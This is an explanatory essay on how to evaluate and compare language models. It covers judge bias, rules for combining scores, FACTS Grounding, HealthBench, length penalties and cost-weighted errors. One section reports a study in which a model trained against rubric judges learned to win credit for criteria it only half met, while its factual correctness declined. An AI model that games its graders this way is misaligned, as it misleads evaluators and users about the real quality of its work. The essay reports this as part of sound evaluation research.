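A false figure should lower the scores for both truthfulness and completeness, since completeness counts only facts stated correctly. Helpfulness can reasonably fall too, because a false answer is less useful. But a false figure is no harder to read than a correct one, so the 0.9-point fall in readability is a sign of a halo effect. A difference in the model's knowledge can't explain that fall, because the rest of the answer is unchanged.

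In the second row, the missing fact barely lowered the judge's completeness score, so that score wouldn't be much use for finding omissions. If individual changes typically vary by about 1 point, the average over 100 answers has a margin of error of about 0.2, so a fall of 0.1 could be chance.

The same method can test for Averaging Bias. A tester can put one false sentence into a three-sentence summary and one into a ten-sentence summary, then ask the judge whether each summary is faithful as a whole. Under the strict rule, both should fail. If the judge fails only the short one, it may be averaging, or it may have missed the error in the longer text. Asking it about the false sentence alone would help show which.

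## How to weigh the properties in an evaluation

Someone still has to choose a model after each property has a sound score. Choosing a more truthful model over a more complete one gives the two properties relative weights, even if no one writes them down.

### Rules for combining scores

In the bridge example, a leaflet listed ten facts and got the opening year wrong. Answer A repeated all ten facts, B silently corrected the year, C gave only two facts, both true, and D reported the leaflet's year and then corrected it. The table shows six ways to combine their scores for faithfulness, truthfulness and coverage of the source.

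| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.733 | 0.970 | D |
| Average with faithfulness doubled | 0.975 | 0.925 | 0.800 | 0.955 | A |
| Product | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.200 | 0.909 | D |
| Harmonic mean | 0.964 | 0.931 | 0.429 | 0.968 | D |
| Perfect faithfulness required, then truthfulness | 0.9 | Out | 1.0 | Out | C |
| Pareto front | On it | Off it | On it | On it | None |

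A weighted sum or average assumes that a gain on one property can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, D beats A by only 0.003. D loses 1/11 on faithfulness and A loses 1/10 on truthfulness, so A wins if faithfulness has more than 1.1 times the weight of truthfulness.

How much a weight matters also depends on how much the scores vary. Coverage runs from 0.2 to 1.0 here and truthfulness only from 0.9 to 1.0, so coverage affects an equally weighted total far more. An evaluator could rescale the scores to the same range, but the total would then depend on which answers were compared.

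When scores are multiplied, a low score on one property makes the others count for less. C has two perfect scores and averages 0.733 with equal weights, but its product is 0.200. The harmonic mean, which F1@K uses to combine precision and recall, penalizes a low score less than the product does.

These rules can also choose balanced models that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose three models score (1.0, 0.2), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.2, 1.0) on truthfulness and completeness. All three are on the Pareto front. Whatever the weights, at least one of the unbalanced models has a weighted average of 0.6 or more, so the balanced model never ranks first. It does rank first if the two scores are multiplied, with a product of about 0.30 compared with 0.20 for each of the others.

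Setting a required minimum assumes that nothing can make up for certain failures. Requiring perfect faithfulness and then ranking by truthfulness selects C, the nearly empty answer, because the rule does not include completeness. Adding a minimum coverage of 0.8 removes C and leaves A, which repeats the leaflet's mistake. The result also depends on the exact minimum chosen. All four answers meet a faithfulness minimum of 0.9, but a minimum of 0.95 rejects D for its one openly labelled correction.

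Reporting the Pareto front avoids choosing weights, but it often leaves several systems to choose from. Here it eliminates only B, which D beats on faithfulness and coverage and equals on truthfulness. Comparing systems on more properties usually eliminates fewer of them, since a system stays on the front if it outscores all the others on any one property.

Measuring the properties better can help more than choosing a better rule for combining them. With the revised faithfulness score, which counts only claims attributed to the leaflet, D wins or ties for first under every rule in the table and is the only answer on the Pareto front. Replacing coverage with completeness also makes D win when faithfulness counts double, by 0.955 to 0.950.

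### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding requires an answer to be minimally helpful before it can get credit for faithfulness. In the original version by Jacovi and colleagues, the three judge models that check for unsupported claims also assess whether the answer addresses the user's request. If all three rate it as failing to do so, the answer counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every claim in it.

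Requiring all three judges to agree removes only the worst answers, and the check lowered the models' average scores by just 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from first place to second, but the top two models were within the margin of error before and after the check.

The effect may have been small because the judges missed most evasive answers. On 450 answers with human labels, the three judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of those that didn't address the request. Since all three had to agree that an answer was evasive, the check could have caught at most 19% of the evasive answers in that test. These figures assume that the published error rates treat evasive answers as the ones to be detected. If the rates meant the opposite, the judges would have rejected most answers, which doesn't fit the small effect.

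The second version, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps the same questions and two checks but uses two newer judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a revised prompt. On 320 human-labelled answers, the published figures imply that GPT-5 passed 32% of the unsupported answers and Gemini passed 51%. The old judges with the old prompt passed 71% to 85% of the same answers. But GPT-5 also wrongly failed 27% of the supported answers and Gemini 17%, compared with 1% to 21% for the old judges.

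Such errors make models look more alike than they are. A judge with GPT-5's error rates passes about 73% of supported answers and 32% of unsupported ones, so if a model's true share of supported answers rises by 10 points, its score from that judge rises by only about 4 points. The benchmark is better for ranking models than for estimating how often each one is faithful. Even the ranking can be wrong, because a judge doesn't make quite the same errors on every model. The original judges, for example, scored their own answers about 3% higher on average.

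### HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, uses points instead of a minimum. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and half the conversations have 11 criteria or fewer. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good answer should do and negative points if it describes something harmful or unwanted. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the scaled total of the points for those criteria.

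*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists the five groups of criteria:

- accuracy, which includes expressing uncertainty when the evidence is unclear
- completeness
- context awareness, such as adapting to the user's role and region
- communication quality, which includes readability
- instruction following

Evaluators can report a score for each group, so a model's gains in completeness needn't hide its losses in accuracy. The total does allow one to offset the other. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a young child's fever, and the physicians' criteria are as follows:

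| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for the child's age and weight | +6 |
| Explains how the dose depends on weight | +5 |
| Lists signs that the child needs a doctor | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Suggests aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 |

An answer that meets all five criteria gets 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60%. A much safer answer, which plainly lists the warning signs and sends the parent to a pharmacist for the dose, gets only 9 points, or 45%. A larger penalty for aspirin would rank the safer answer first, but only a required minimum would guarantee that other points could never make up for the dangerous advice.

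OpenAI released two other versions alongside the original HealthBench. According to The Decoder, HealthBench Consensus keeps only the most thoroughly validated criteria, and HealthBench Hard has 1,000 especially difficult cases. A later version, HealthBench Professional, tests answers to clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), its 525 tasks cover 26 specialties and come from 15,079 conversations between physicians and a model. *MDIA* also warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models provides the benchmark. The best score it lists from OpenAI's paper, 0.590, belongs to OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

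The criteria can also be wrong. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared 1,135 HealthBench Professional criteria with medical guidelines, using Gemini 3 Flash Preview and some manual checks. Of the 985 clinical criteria, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. Most of the rest concerned points that the guidelines did not cover. The benchmark's accuracy score is therefore mostly well founded, but a truthful answer can occasionally lose marks.

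### Whether long answers earn too much

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts for length, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

*adjusted score* = *score* − *c* × (*characters in the answer* − 2,000)

For HealthBench Professional, *c* is 0.0000294, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points on a 100-point scale. The report also adjusts HealthBench Hard scores, by 7.84 points per 1,000 characters. On Hard, KMed-31B scored 25.25 after adjustment and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters respectively, so KMed-31B must have been ahead before adjustment, by roughly 42 to 39.

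*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested the effect of length by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. DeepSeek's median length rose from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 800 to 2,500. Both models scored higher when they wrote more. But the request also changed what the answers contained, so the higher scores may have been deserved.

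*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found evidence that judges with a list of criteria don't reward length itself. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly identical average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though their answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters respectively. The paper concludes that the judges reward answers for covering the criteria, and that longer answers to a question usually cover more of them.

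If so, the adjustment also penalises useful content, because a paragraph of warning signs lowers the score as much as an equally long paragraph of padding. The different rates for Professional and Hard don't measure the reader's time either, since 1,000 characters take about as long to read in both. Applied literally, the formula would give an empty answer that earned no points on Hard an adjusted score of 15.7, less than 10 points behind KMed-31B.

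Measuring excess length separately avoids these problems. YapBench, the benchmark in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), uses questions that need only a short answer and compares each reply with the shortest one that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. An evaluator can then see whether a model is complete but wordy, which the adjusted score hides. This works less well for complex medical questions, where experts may disagree about how much is sufficient.

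### Training on the criteria

Lists of criteria become less reliable as measures when developers also use them for training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to meet criteria for medical and science answers. One judge model scored the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions afterwards.

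With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

A stronger training judge didn't solve the whole problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the criteria, but preferred the original model's when they rated overall quality without the criteria. Completeness had improved, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. This may be partly because every criterion in the training data had a positive weight, so none subtracted points for false or irrelevant additions. HealthBench's negative points should help, but only with mistakes that its physicians anticipated.

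### A minimum number of criteria

Zheng and colleagues built a Chinese medical benchmark that limits how far scattered successes can add up. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets nothing:

*credit* = max(0, *criteria met* − 9) ÷ 21

They chose ten because physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases met 10.2 criteria on average. The 11 models they tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule. The physicians met 34.0% of the criteria, less than any of the models. Different graders marked the two groups, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that the criteria reward more thoroughness than many doctors consider necessary.

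The threshold doesn't require any particular criterion, so an answer can pass by meeting ten minor ones and still omit a vital warning. It also gives uneven models higher scores, which seems unintended. A model that meets 5 criteria in one case and 15 in another averages 14% credit, while a model that meets 10 in both averages 5%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that counting every criterion equally doesn't reflect how serious an error is. They leave weighted criteria and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

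### Fixed and changing priorities

Developers also have to decide what a model should do when two goals conflict. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that models should be helpful, honest and harmless, but left open which goal should give way. *Position: We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the order should depend on the task and the user. The paper also discusses later rules from OpenAI researchers, which sort replies into full compliance, soft refusal and hard refusal, and points out that choosing among these can require knowing the user's intent, which the model often can't see.

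For education, their order puts harmlessness before helpfulness, with honesty about what the AI can do as the foundation for both. For creative work, helpfulness comes first and honesty second, within limits that prevent harm. The order can also change during a task. In their financial example, helpfulness comes first while a customer explores goals, and honesty about risk comes first when the customer invests. This seems too lenient about the first stage, because later honesty may not help much if the customer has already chosen goals using false figures.

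Such an order can guide designers, but it is not a complete scoring rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work could attach numbers to the priorities. Without numbers, a strict reading would let even a tiny difference on the first property outweigh any differences on the lower-ranked ones. In the bridge example, ranking by faithfulness and then coverage selects A, ranking by faithfulness and then truthfulness selects C, and ranking by truthfulness and then coverage selects D.

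### Different properties for different uses

Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025), in *DICE*, argue that the list of properties should also depend on the use. They propose five that apply everywhere: faithfulness (here meaning that the model follows instructions), coherence, robustness to rewording, honesty about the limits of its knowledge, and efficiency. The people who will use the system then add their own. A psychiatrist who wants a model to conduct preliminary interviews might add harm prevention and sycophancy, since a patient with delusions could ask how to remove a chip from their brain.

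*DICE* leaves accuracy off the shared list because some uses, such as creative writing, have no right answer. It also omits "helpful, honest and harmless" because the terms are too broad to measure precisely. Both omissions are reasonable for a universal list, but a hospital that used only the five shared properties would have no direct measure of whether its summaries were true. *DICE* also gives no method for combining the results, so two hospitals could measure the same things and still choose different models.

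The reasons for using a single number are mostly practical. A buyer comparing 15 models on four tests has 60 scores to consider, and a developer training a model by reinforcement learning has to combine the scores into one reward. Cheng and colleagues say that separate results give the fullest picture, but they also publish the average of their four test scores to make comparison easier. This is a sensible compromise as long as readers can see the separate scores and apply their own weights.

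### Setting weights from the cost of mistakes

An evaluator can estimate those weights from the harm that each kind of failure does. For a false claim:

*cost* = *harm if the reader believes it* × *chance that the reader doesn't catch it* + *time wasted on it*

An omission is often harder to catch, because the answer gives the reader no reason to look for the missing fact. A refusal, or a note that the model couldn't find something, slows the reader down but at least reveals the gap.

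The reader of a discharge summary is often the patient's next doctor, but the patient is the one harmed by its errors. That doctor may not have the hospital's full records, so a wrong dose is hard to catch and a missing allergy is even harder. A note that says "no allergy record found" might require only a phone call. True statements with no support in the records should also count as errors here, as Shing and colleagues argued.

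In a legal search, the client bears most of the harm from errors, but the lawyer can look up every case the model cites. An invented case wastes a few minutes if the lawyer checks it and may do serious damage if the lawyer doesn't. A relevant case the search missed can be worse, because the lawyer may never learn that it exists.

Someone brainstorming names for a café can reject a bad suggestion in a second. The main risk is missing a good name, and caveats mostly get in the way. But if the output includes a claim that no other café uses a name, the user may need to check it before ordering a sign.

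The figures for harm and wasted time in this table are invented and in arbitrary units. In the legal search, each false claim wastes 2 units of time. The lawyer misses 5% of the false claims, and each one the lawyer believes does 100 units of harm.

| Use | False claim | Unmentioned omission | Gap the model points out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 80 | 45 | 5 |
| Legal search | 7 | 40 | 5 |
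| Brainstorming | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose three assistants each handle 100 relevant items. The first answers nearly everything, the second leaves out doubtful items without saying so, and the third points out most of its gaps. The last three columns multiply their failures by the weights above, so lower scores are better.

| Assistant | False | Omitted | Pointed out | Discharge summary | Legal search | Brainstorming |
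|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers nearly everything | 8 | 3 | 0 | 775 | 176 | 14 |
| Omits doubtful items | 2 | 28 | 0 | 1,420 | 1,134 | 58 |
| Points out gaps | 2 | 3 | 25 | 420 | 259 | 83 |

The assistant that points out gaps is best for discharge summaries and worst for brainstorming. The one that omits doubtful items is never best, although it ties for the highest factual precision, at 97%.

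Compared with the assistant that answers nearly everything, the one that points out gaps makes six fewer false claims and reports 25 gaps. It is the better choice if a false claim does more than about 4.2 times as much harm as a reported gap (25 ÷ 6). In the legal search, this is true if the lawyer misses more than about 19% of the false claims. A lawyer who checks carefully may therefore be better off with the assistant that answers nearly everything.

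This method assumes that the harms from different errors add up and that every false claim in a given use is equally harmful. Both assumptions are only approximate. A wrong dose, for example, matters more than a wrong ward number. An evaluator can divide errors into a few levels of severity and ask users to compare them, such as by asking how many missing minor facts they would accept to avoid one wrong dose. The answers will be rough, but people can examine and dispute them more easily than a default of equal weights.

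### A procedure for comparing models

1. Define each property for the intended use, including which text counts as the source, which facts are important and what the model may add. Do this before looking at any results, so that nobody can choose definitions that favour a particular model.

2. Measure the properties separately on the same set of answers. Keep the number of false claims, omissions and refusals as well as the percentages, because precision and recall have different denominators and can't use the costs above directly.

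3. Test whether the scores overlap by damaging good answers in one way at a time. If two scores respond to the same damage in the same way, combine them or drop one, or else the total will count that quality twice.

4. Compare models at similar lengths and similar rates of answering, or report how the scores change with each. In the FACTS test of knowledge from memory, OpenAI's o3 was right on 57.0% of all questions and GPT-5 on 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Among the questions they attempted, GPT-5 was ahead by 64.3% to 58.2%. If o3 declined as often as GPT-5, it could match GPT-5's 64.3% only if about 89% of the extra answers it withheld were wrong.

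5. Set minimums for failures that nothing else can make up for, and check that the test is large enough to detect them. If a model invents no allergies in 50 summaries, its true rate could still be about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 summaries with no such error.

6. Combine the remaining scores using the estimated costs, and publish the separate scores beside the total. If nobody can agree on the costs, report the Pareto front instead.

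7. Vary the weights and report whether the ranking holds. In the bridge example, if every combination of weights is equally likely, D wins about 49% of the time, A 45% and C 6%, so the narrow win for D with equal weights means little. In the FACTS results from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro stays ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the document test counts more than six times as much as each of the others. But if the search test counts just 1.1 times as much as the others, GPT-5 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro for second place.
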